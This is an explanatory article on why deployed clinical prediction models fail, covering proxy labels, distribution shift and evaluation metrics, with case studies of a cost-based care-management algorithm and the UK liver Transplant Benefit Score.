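# Failures of Deployed Clinical Prediction Models: Misspecified Objectives and Distribution Shift

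## How clinical prediction models are built, used and judged

A clinical prediction model is a formula or learned model that turns a patient's data into a score for a present or future health outcome. Some are short equations that a doctor can work out by hand, while others are neural networks that run inside a hospital's record system and score every patient. Hospitals use these scores to decide whom to check on first, and insurers and health services use them to choose people for extra care. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews that counted 263 models in obstetrics, 363 for cardiovascular disease and 606 related to covid-19. The cardiovascular reviewers concluded that it remained unclear whether most of the models were useful, partly because of a lack of outside testing.

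Researchers have documented in detail how a few widely used clinical prediction models failed. Among the best known are an algorithm that ranked patients for extra care by their predicted costs, and the Epic sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals ran inside their record software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The recurring explanations are that the developers trained the model to predict the wrong thing, or that a hospital used it on data unlike its training data. These problems need different fixes, but the usual performance figures are often not enough to tell which one caused a failure.

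### From hospital record to bedside alert

Suppose a hospital wants to find ward patients who are about to become dangerously ill, early enough for a rapid-response team to help. Before using any data, the developers have to decide which patients the model will cover, what it should predict, who will read the score and what decision the score will inform. In this example, the patients are adults on general wards, the reader is a nurse, and the decision is whether to call the team.

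The target is what the users want to know, in this case whether the patient's body is starting to fail. The hospital doesn't record this directly, so the developers choose something it does record, "transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest within 24 hours". That recorded quantity is the label. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for the target. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, list the same events as the usual stand-ins for deterioration, and note that they vary with the hospital and its patients.

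Developers next choose the inputs, such as age, pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and recent laboratory results. The inputs may include only information that exists at the moment of prediction. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for use before an operation, which cannot use measurements taken during or after it. Breaking this rule is one form of leakage, which means training or testing a model with information that staff would not have, or could not use, when they need the prediction.

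Training then works on past hospital stays, each with its inputs and its label. In a logistic regression, a common and simple kind of model, the risk is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where each x is an input and each b a weight. The fitting procedure tries a set of weights, computes a risk for every past patient, measures how far those risks lie from what happened, and adjusts the weights until the total error stops falling. A neural network has many more weights and a more complicated formula, but the principle is the same. Deterioration appears nowhere in the procedure. The only thing that pulls on the weights is the label.

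A model with many weights fitted to few patients also learns chance patterns in the training data, so it performs better on those patients than it will on new ones. Developers therefore test it on patients they kept out of the training data, which is called internal validation. External validation tests the model on patients from outside the development data, such as those from another hospital or a later year.

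In use, the software reads the latest inputs every hour and computes a risk. If the risk reaches a threshold, say 10%, the software pages the nurse. Choosing the threshold is a medical judgment about how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that acting at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

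### Judging the alert on 1,000 patients

Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the rate of deterioration on general wards at about 2 per 100 patient-days, so if the alert monitors 1,000 patients for a day, about 20 of them will deteriorate. One of the sample scores in their paper has an AUROC of 0.93, catches 85% of cases and produces 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. For 1,000 patients, the daily results would be roughly as follows.

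| | Deteriorated | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 17 | 143 | 160 |
| No alert | 3 | 837 | 840 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 17 of 20, or 85%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 837 of 980, also about 85%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 17 of 160, or about 11%. A nurse responding to an alert needs the positive predictive value, because the other two measures group patients by an outcome that isn't yet known. In this example, about nine in ten alerts are false.

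How does that square with an AUROC of 0.93? AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 20 patients who deteriorated and the 980 who did not form 19,600 possible pairs, and in about 18,200 of them the deteriorating patient has the higher score. That is good ranking. But the stable patients outnumber the others 49 to 1, and a modest error rate among 980 people produces far more alerts than a high success rate among 20. AUROC compares patients pair by pair, so the 49-to-1 ratio drops out of it. The ratio comes back in the formula for positive predictive value (PPV):

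PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Romero-Brufau and colleagues conclude that AUROC can give misleading reassurance about early warning scores. Their second sample score has a lower AUROC, 0.88, but at one threshold it detects 70% of cases with a PPV of 30%. In the same 1,000 patients, it would detect 14 cases and raise about 33 false alarms, and many wards would prefer it. Van Calster and colleagues object to the word "misleading" because AUROC measures ranking and was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors. But they agree that no AUROC, however high, is enough to make a model useful.

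An alert with a PPV of 11% may still be useful, because a bedside check is quick and a missed cardiac arrest is serious. Van Calster and colleagues recommend weighing the two with net benefit, which is the number of true alerts minus a fraction of the number of false ones. If the ward accepts nine false alarms per true alert, each false alarm counts as a ninth of a true alert, and the net benefit is 17 − 143/9, or about 1 per 1,000 patients, which is barely better than having no alert. If the ward accepts only four, the net benefit is 17 − 143/4, or about −19, and the staff would do better to switch the alert off.

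Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will deteriorate. Suppose the 160 flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 20%. The model then predicts 32 deteriorations, but the table shows 17, so the average predicted risk is nearly double the observed rate. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every risk by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.93, but the pager would never sound because no patient would reach the 10% threshold.

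### Target, label, prediction, decision

All these measures compare the model's output with the label. They cover one link in a longer chain:

target → label → prediction → decision.

In the invented hospital, the label can differ from the target for ordinary reasons. One patient deteriorates on a night when intensive care is full, stays on the ward, and is recorded as a "no". Another moves to intensive care for planned monitoring and is recorded as a "yes". A third starts to deteriorate, but a nurse steps in early enough to avoid a transfer, so the record is again a "no", although this is exactly the patient the alert should find. If such errors fall evenly across patients, they mostly add noise to the predictions. If staff tend to transfer one group of patients later than others, the model will give that group scores that are too low for its condition. Label bias is a gap between label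 and target that differs systematically between groups of patients.

In a specification failure, the model does what its developers built it to do, but its users needed something else. The chain breaks between target and label, or between prediction and decision. The nurse, for instance, has to decide which patients a visit would help. Some of the patients at highest risk are already getting everything the team could offer, so even a perfect ranking by risk may be the wrong ranking for that decision. A break between label and prediction is a different kind of failure, in which the model predicts badly.

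Better record-keeping doesn't always close the gap between label and target. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a 1990s case in which researchers trained models on the deaths of pneumonia patients to help decide whom to admit. One model produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The deaths were correctly recorded, but doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. To decide whom to admit, doctors wanted to know the risk under equal treatment, but the labels reflected the treatment patients actually got. Tal argues that when labels and target differ in this way, accuracy measured on the labels overstates accuracy about the target, even if every label is true.

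Decisions also feed back into the data. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, model decisions as affecting both the target outcome and its proxy. For example, enrolling someone in a treatment program can improve their health while raising their medical costs, so cost, as a proxy for health, gets worse as the patient gets better. This feedback can make a harmful model look accurate. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with poor predicted survival and those patients die, the prediction comes true partly because the treatment was withheld. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that models with strong discrimination (good ranking, as measured by AUROC) or good calibration after deployment can worsen patients' outcomes through such self-fulfilling prophecies.

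### When the data change

The other explanation for failure leaves the choice of label alone. Write X for the inputs and Y for the label. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, define it, as is standard, as a change in the joint distribution of the two:

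P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y).

The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y), and the main types of shift differ in which factor changes. The clinical examples here come from *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone: the mix of patients changes, but each kind of patient carries the same risk as before. This can happen when an urban hospital takes over rural practices. If the model had captured the risks correctly for every kind of patient, its predictions would still be right. In practice, it fits poorly for kinds of patients who were rare in the training data, and the new patients may be of those kinds.

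In prevalence shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, but people who have it look the same as in summer. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but PPV changes. If 4% of the ward patients deteriorate instead of 2%, the alert catches 34 of the 40 who deteriorate, raises about 140 false alarms, and its PPV rises from 11% to 20%. At 1%, only about one alert in 18 is true. The model's predictions are easy to correct if the new prevalence is known. *Shift Happens* (2021) sets out the correction by Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each patient's odds by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. A patient whose risk was 10% when 2% of patients deteriorated has a risk of about 18% when 4% do.

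A change in P(Y | X), often called concept shift, is the hardest type of shift to repair. For example, once many patients take statins, the same measurements indicate a lower risk of heart disease than they did when the model was trained. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks this type as the most severe and lists changes in diagnostic criteria and outcome definitions among its causes. Old data may help little because they describe a relationship that no longer holds.

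These categories overlap. A change in prevalence also changes P(Y | X), by Bayes' theorem, so defining a type of shift requires stating what stays fixed. Researchers also differ over how broadly to use the term "concept shift". Real shifts combine several types. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a brain-scan model built on high-resolution research images, mostly of older patients, and then used with ordinary clinical scanners. The images, the patients' ages and the frequency of each type of tumor all differ between the two settings.

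### Telling the two causes apart

Suppose a second hospital installs the invented alert, and its analysts report an AUROC of 0.70 where the developers had reported 0.93. Any one of three things could explain the gap. The second hospital may have different patients or machines. Its analysts may have had doctors read the charts and judge who deteriorated, while the developers scored the model against transfers to intensive care. Or overfitting may have inflated the developers' figure.

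More evidence can help distinguish distribution shift from a misspecified label. The analysts can rescore the model at the second hospital against the developers' original label. If the AUROC returns to 0.93, the new patients are not the problem, and the label probably is. The analysts can also return to the first hospital and compare the scores with a better measure of the target. If the model fails there, shift cannot be the reason, because the model was trained on that population. Retraining on new local data with the same label is also informative, because it should repair much of the damage from shift but will reproduce a specification failure.

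For the part that is due to shift, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to divide up the loss. Let R_train(x) and R_use(x) be the model's average error on patients with inputs x, in training and in use, and let S be a population made up of the kinds of patient common to both. The total rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

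1. E_S[R_train] − E_train[R_train], the effect of moving from the training patients to the shared ones;
2. E_S[R_use − R_train], the effect of a changed relation between inputs and label, for the same patients;
3. E_use[R_use] − E_S[R_use], the effect of moving from the shared patients to those met in use.

If the middle term is large, the developers need newly labeled data or different inputs. If the last term dominates, they should collect more of the patients whom the training data lacked. The method needs at least some labels from the new setting, since without them the analyst can easily misidentify the kind of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that changes in image characteristics and in disease prevalence can alter a model's outputs in much the same way, and that the usual correction for prevalence assumes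 nothing else has changed. More fundamentally, every term in the sum measures error against the label Y, so a gap between label and target that is the same in both settings adds nothing to any term, however wide it is.

Misspecified objectives and distribution shift are sometimes hard to separate even in principle. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a study in which recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after the US introduced new billing codes and payment categories for sepsis, while reported mortality among these patients fell. For a model trained on the older codes, that is a shift in P(Y | X). But a diagnosis code that responds so strongly to payment was already a doubtful proxy for sepsis. In a case like this, it makes more sense to ask how much each cause contributed than to pick one.

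### What each kind of study can establish

Audits of the objective detect specification failures most directly, by comparing a model's scores with a better measure of the target for the same patients. Researchers found the problem with the cost-based algorithm this way. External validation tests the unchanged model on outside patients, as researchers did with the Epic sepsis model, but a poor result does not identify the cause. Riley and colleagues add that some miscalibration should be expected at any new site, and more when the site's patients, measurements or definition of the outcome differ more from the original's. Comparisons of one model across several hospitals or years are better evidence of shift, because the model stays the same while the data vary.

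Measurement studies compare an instrument with a more accurate one. They can reveal errors that enter the data before any model runs, such as the errors that pulse oximeters (fingertip sensors for blood oxygen) make on darker skin. In controlled experiments, researchers change one feature of the input or the training data and see whether the score changes. This gives strong evidence about mechanism, though often in artificial conditions. Trials test whether patients do better when staff see the scores. Van Calster and colleagues state plainly that good discrimination and calibration do not justify using a model to guide decisions. Lawsuits, recalls and hospital surveys seldom isolate a statistical cause, but they can reveal what a manufacturer knew and whether anyone at the hospital had checked the model.

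## Audits of what a model was told to predict

Outsiders can seldom audit a model's objective, because companies usually keep their algorithms and training data private. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually full access to one widely used commercial algorithm. They had its scores, inputs and label, along with medical records that showed how ill each patient turned out to be.

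Large US health systems and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want them to go to the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

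### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm computed a score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider enrolling them if they scored above the 55th.

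If the score measures need, Black and White patients with the same score should on average be equally ill. With R for the score and H for the patient's health in the year it covers, measured here as the number of active chronic conditions, the algorithm passes the test if

E[H | R, White] = E[H | R, Black]

at every value of R. It failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs pointed the same way. At equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anemia and cholesterol. From other studies of how these measurements relate to survival, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in blood pressure alone implied a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the difference in blood sugar control a 30% difference.

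They then ran the same test with costs in place of health and found that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict costs, using each patient's total medical spending in the coming year as the label.

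The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. The system spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Insurance can't explain the gap, since all the patients were insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to relationships between Black patients and their doctors. They cite a randomized trial in which Black patients were more likely to take up recommended preventive care when assigned to a Black doctor than to a White one.

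Someone making a simpler check, comparing only average scores and costs by race, might have concluded that the algorithm slightly favored Black patients. At the hospital, their average score was slightly higher than White patients' (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), as was their average cost ($8,442 against $7,540). But they also had more active conditions, an average of 1.9 against 1.2. As a crude ratio, spending per condition was about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients.

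### Why an accurate cost model misranks need

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 patients, A and B, have the same illnesses. The health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on group A and $1,500 on group B, whose patients find it harder to get appointments.

| Conditions | Patients in each group | Cost per patient, group A | Cost per patient, group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
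| 2 | 30 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 20 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 10 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

Suppose that a model predicts these costs perfectly, and that a program has 40 places for the patients with the highest predicted costs. The first ten places go to the patients in group A with four conditions. The other 30 go to the patients with a predicted cost of $6,000: 20 from group A with three conditions and ten from group B with four. Group B gets a quarter of the places. Its 20 patients with three conditions get none, although they are as ill as the 20 patients from group A who got in with three. If the hospital ranked patients by number of conditions and split ties evenly between the groups, each group would get 20 places.

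The general argument takes two lines. Let C be cost, and suppose that spending in group g is s_g dollars per unit of need. A score that is well calibrated for cost in both groups satisfies E[C | R, g] = R, and so

E[H | R, g] = R / s_g.

Equal scores mean equal need only if s_A = s_B. In the example, s_A is 2,000 and s_B is 1,500, so four conditions in group B earn the same score as three in group A. The formula does not depend on the model's accuracy, so more data or a better algorithm will not close the gap.

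Trying to make a cost-prediction model fairer can make it worse at ranking patients by need. Suppose the model sees only a patient's number of conditions, not their group. For a patient with three conditions, it predicts $5,250, the average of $6,000 for group A and $4,500 for group B. It ranks need perfectly but fails the test on costs, because it predicts too little for group A and too much for group B. If an analyst tried to correct this by adding group membership to the inputs, the model would misrank patients again.

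Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, found this effect in a synthetic copy of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Their first model predicted spending without using race. At the same score, White patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. When they added race as an input, the costs evened out, but the gap in conditions grew. They propose a definition of a biased proxy that covers such cases. Let Ĉ be the best possible prediction of the proxy from all the inputs, including the group. The proxy is biased if

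E[H | Ĉ, A] ≠ E[H | Ĉ, B].

In other words, even a perfect model of the proxy would leave the two groups with different levels of need at the same score.

To estimate how much the bias mattered for the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients put forward for the program from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure is best read as a measure of the racial gap, because the simulation used the conditions each patient turned out to have, which no model could know in advance. The models the researchers later trained did not come close to 46.5%.

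### Retraining with a different label

The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. The models used the same method and the same inputs, which excluded race. They differed only in the label they were trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. For each model, the table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by patients who scored above the 97th percentile.

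| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although the three models are similar by the usual standards. Each does reasonably well on the outcomes it was not trained to predict, and a developer could defend any of the labels.

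The first row also points to the label, rather than distribution shift, as the cause of the failure. The developers had trained the commercial algorithm on national data, which might have suited this hospital poorly. But the total-cost model was trained on the hospital's own patients, and its highest-risk group had an even smaller Black share than the commercial algorithm's. Together with the good calibration on costs, this result makes the case one of the clearest examples of specification failure in the medical literature.

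Doctors corrected little of this racial disparity. They made most of the enrollment decisions, using the score as a prompt, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the program were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted conditions, again among those with similar scores, would have given 26.9%.

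Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some of that reduction was to be expected because the new label included health. Still, the change required no special fairness technique. The researchers and the manufacturer agreed to keep working, without payment, on a better label for a future version.

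### When extra inputs do harm

Developers commonly give a model every input they have, assuming that extra inputs may help and won't do harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this approach can fail when the label is a proxy.

Let Y be the target and Y′ the proxy. A simple model predicts the proxy from inputs X, and a fuller model predicts it from X and some extra inputs Z. The theorem compares their average squared errors on the target:

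error of fuller model − error of simple model = V − 2K.

V is the amount by which the extra inputs reduce squared error on the proxy, and it is never negative. K is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the target among patients with the same X. If the proxy is the target, K equals V, the difference is −V, and the usual advice holds. The extra inputs improve predictions of the target only when K is more than half of V. If K is zero or negative, the error on the target rises by at least as much as the error on the proxy falls.

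The invented groups show the extreme case. If need is measured in dollars, at $1,750 per condition, a model that uses only the number of conditions predicts $5,250 for someone with three, which is exactly right. If the model also uses group membership, its predictions are $750 too high for patients in group A and $750 too low for those in group B. Once the number of conditions is known, the group adds no information about need, so K is zero and the whole effect of including group membership is harm.

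Inputs that improve predictions of a proxy but worsen predictions of the target tend to be ones that affect how the proxy gets recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use the example of arrests, a common proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person will probably be arrested again sooner, but has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offenses to build up the same record where there are more police. Including neighborhood therefore improves predictions of arrests but shifts predictions of crime in the wrong direction. For a single extra input, and under some conditions on the form of the model, the researchers show that developers should leave the input out if its correlations with the proxy and the target have opposite signs after accounting for the other inputs.

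In health care, past spending is the obvious predictor to question. Of two patients with the same diagnoses, the one who cost more last year will probably cost more next year. Part of that difference reflects severity that the diagnosis codes miss, so past spending carries some information about need. The rest reflects easier access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested which part dominates, using the same synthetic data. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every program size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions in the following year, and it selected more Black patients.

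The result is striking for a model with less information and the wrong label, but the removed inputs included race, age and sex as well as past spending, and the commercial algorithm had never used race. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much the commercial algorithm would have improved from dropping past costs alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also note that the most direct remedy is to collect data on the target itself, even if only for some people, because without it the choice of inputs rests on assumptions that nobody can check.

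### Is cost the wrong target?

Programs like these exist partly to save money, and a hospital or insurer that pays for one may reasonably want to find expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this and call the manufacturer's choice of label reasonable. The industry made the same choice, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. For some purposes, cost is the actual target. Medicare, for example, pays private insurers more for members whose care it expects to be expensive.

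The argument for predicting total cost is weaker for a care management program. By predicting cost, the algorithm failed at its stated purpose of identifying complex health needs. Total cost is a doubtful label even on financial grounds. Obermeyer and colleagues report that these programs raise spending on primary care and home health, and save money by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital. The costs worth predicting are therefore the avoidable ones. In the retraining experiment, the patients chosen by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.2% for the chronic-conditions model and 21.5% for a model trained on avoidable costs. A manager concerned only with money would have lost almost nothing by ranking patients on illness instead of total cost, and would have done best by ranking them on avoidable costs.

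A second objection is that the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and a count treats mild asthma and kidney failure alike. The first problem probably makes the reported gap too small, because Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9) and so, if anything, fewer chances to be diagnosed, although they also had more emergency visits. The laboratory results partly address the second problem, because they measure severity and still show Black patients to be sicker at equal scores. Mhasawade and colleagues still have to assume that chronic conditions are an unbiased proxy for health, and they acknowledge that their method needs at least one such proxy to expose a biased one.

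The hardest objection applies to cost and need alike. A hospital with limited places wants to know whom the program would help, and that is a causal quantity:

benefit = P(crisis without the program) − P(crisis with the program).

The program might lower one patient's risk of a crisis this year from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 15%. The second patient benefits three times as much despite having half the risk. No record shows the same patient's outcome both with and without the program, so a developer can't use benefit as an ordinary label. Estimating it requires a trial or a very careful comparison of similar patients inside and outside the program. Obermeyer and colleagues state that health systems skip this step by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Their audit relies on the same assumption. It shows that the algorithm passed over sicker Black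 patients for healthier White ones, which defeats the program's aim of selecting the patients with the greatest needs, but it doesn't show how much the patients who missed out would have benefited.

### A score built to measure benefit

The UK's transplant service did try to rank patients by benefit. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began offering livers from donors who had died by brain-death criteria to named patients across the country. Previously, the local transplant center had the first offer and gave the liver to its sickest suitable patient, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Roadshow Presentation*. Now a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every eligible patient from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

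Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models behind the score, both built from the national transplant registry. One predicts survival on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between them, counted only over the first five years. If T₁ is how long a patient would live with the liver and T₀ how long without a transplant, both in years, then

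score = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)].

In principle, the Transplant Benefit Score answers the objection about need and benefit, because it estimates a patient's survival both with and without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the score's aims as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The problem is largely that the score counts survival only up to five years.

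A 30-year-old who would live for three years without a transplant and 35 with one would gain 32 years. A 65-year-old who would live for one year without a transplant and 13 with one would gain 12. If only the first five years of survival count, the younger patient's gain is two years and the older patient's is four, so the older patient goes first.

Real patients show the same pattern. Among people assessed at the Scottish transplant unit since 2002, those aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the standard measures. But the older group had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for the younger group. Three-quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, while three-quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same in both groups, at 1,599 and 1,573 days out of a possible 1,825. Nearly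 all of the difference came from the waiting-list model, which predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the five-year cap turned the score back into a measure of need, although the service had adopted it to take benefit into account. About 85% of transplant patients survive for five years, so the first term, expected survival with a transplant, is around four and a half years for almost everyone. Subtracting the second term, expected survival without a transplant, therefore ranks patients by how soon they would die without one. The researchers think the scheme may still save lives, because it may measure need better than the old formula did and because livers now cross regional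 boundaries.

Like total cost, the five-year label was convenient, because the developers had no more than five years of follow-up data readily available. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group objected that the cap would understate the gain for younger people. Narayanan and colleagues quote the group's submission and note that when the developers discussed the cap's limitations in 2024, they still did not mention its effect on younger patients.

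The public learned of the problem mostly through Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whose case the *Financial Times* reported in November 2023. She had discovered by accident that an algorithm would decide when she got a liver. She found that her doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and that there was no appeal. She used a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team to work out how the algorithm treated younger people. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The Scottish figures suggest that this is slightly overstated. Younger patients could reach the top of the list, but many had to be far sicker than the older patients they were competing with.

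### Cancer that appeared to lengthen life

The same calculator team had earlier helped find out why the score rarely gave livers to patients with liver cancer during the scheme's first three years. Most patients on the list have chronic liver disease, and some of them also have liver cancer. Those with cancer were 1.58 times as likely as other patients on the list to die waiting or become too ill for a transplant (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet* that Harrison co-wrote, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with chronic liver disease, calculated their scores, then gave the same patients cancer and calculated the scores again.

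The waiting-list model predicted that cancer would lengthen survival without a transplant. The median relative effect on predicted survival was 2.08 for a small tumor, 1.49 for a large one and 2.07 for several tumors. The score subtracts survival without a transplant, so developing cancer lowered a patient's score and made an offer less likely.

This would have been hard to spot by reading the formula. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score uses separate sets of models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people, so there is no single weight for cancer that a reader could check for the wrong sign. They suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other respects. This is medically plausible. Some people join the list because of a tumor while their liver still works fairly well, and as a group they might well live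 longer than people whose livers are failing. That would not mean that a tumor lengthens the life of someone whose liver is already failing.

This looks like a different kind of failure from the five-year cap. Survival without a transplant was the right thing to predict, but the model got it wrong for particular patients, probably because it applied a pattern learned from one population to a different one. That resembles distribution shift, although both populations were in the training data from the start. This explanation is less certain than the one for the cap, which is arithmetic. The simulation proves that the output was implausible, but it can't identify which feature of the registry data produced it. One alternative is to put all patients in the same model. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a benefit score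 that does this, which allows a direct comparison between patients with and without the cancer.

Transplant doctors in Leeds and London defended the UK scheme in a reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's summary posted under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that deaths on the waiting list had fallen, and that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The second point is a reasonable defense of making some cancer patients wait, but it concerns cancer patients as a group, and the simulation changed only whether each patient had cancer.

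### What the transplant service changed

In October 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant replaced the numbers used to calculate the score, a revision that Narayanan and colleagues attribute to the cancer problem. In May 2023 it also set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero, but it kept the five-year limit in both revisions.

The evidence on whether the scheme reduced deaths is mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, and the pandemic disrupted several of those years. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. None of these overall figures could have revealed the age problem, because a scheme can lower total deaths on the list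 while moving livers from younger patients to older ones.

In April 2025 seven patient organizations sent a joint statement to the committee formally reviewing the scheme. They asked the committee to look beyond the five-year cap, reconsider the weight given to age, and consider quality of life on the waiting list (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. One patient in the statement described waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second. The groups also asked whether the 2022 revision had helped cancer patients in the two and a half years since it took effect.

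The review recommended that the revised scheme not use age at all, according to PSC Support's *Response to the NLOS Review*, which supported the idea. By late 2025 the committee had finished its work. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* named Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, as joint leader of the next phase, implementing the recommendations. NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement the changes, according to its *Summary from SCR* (2025).

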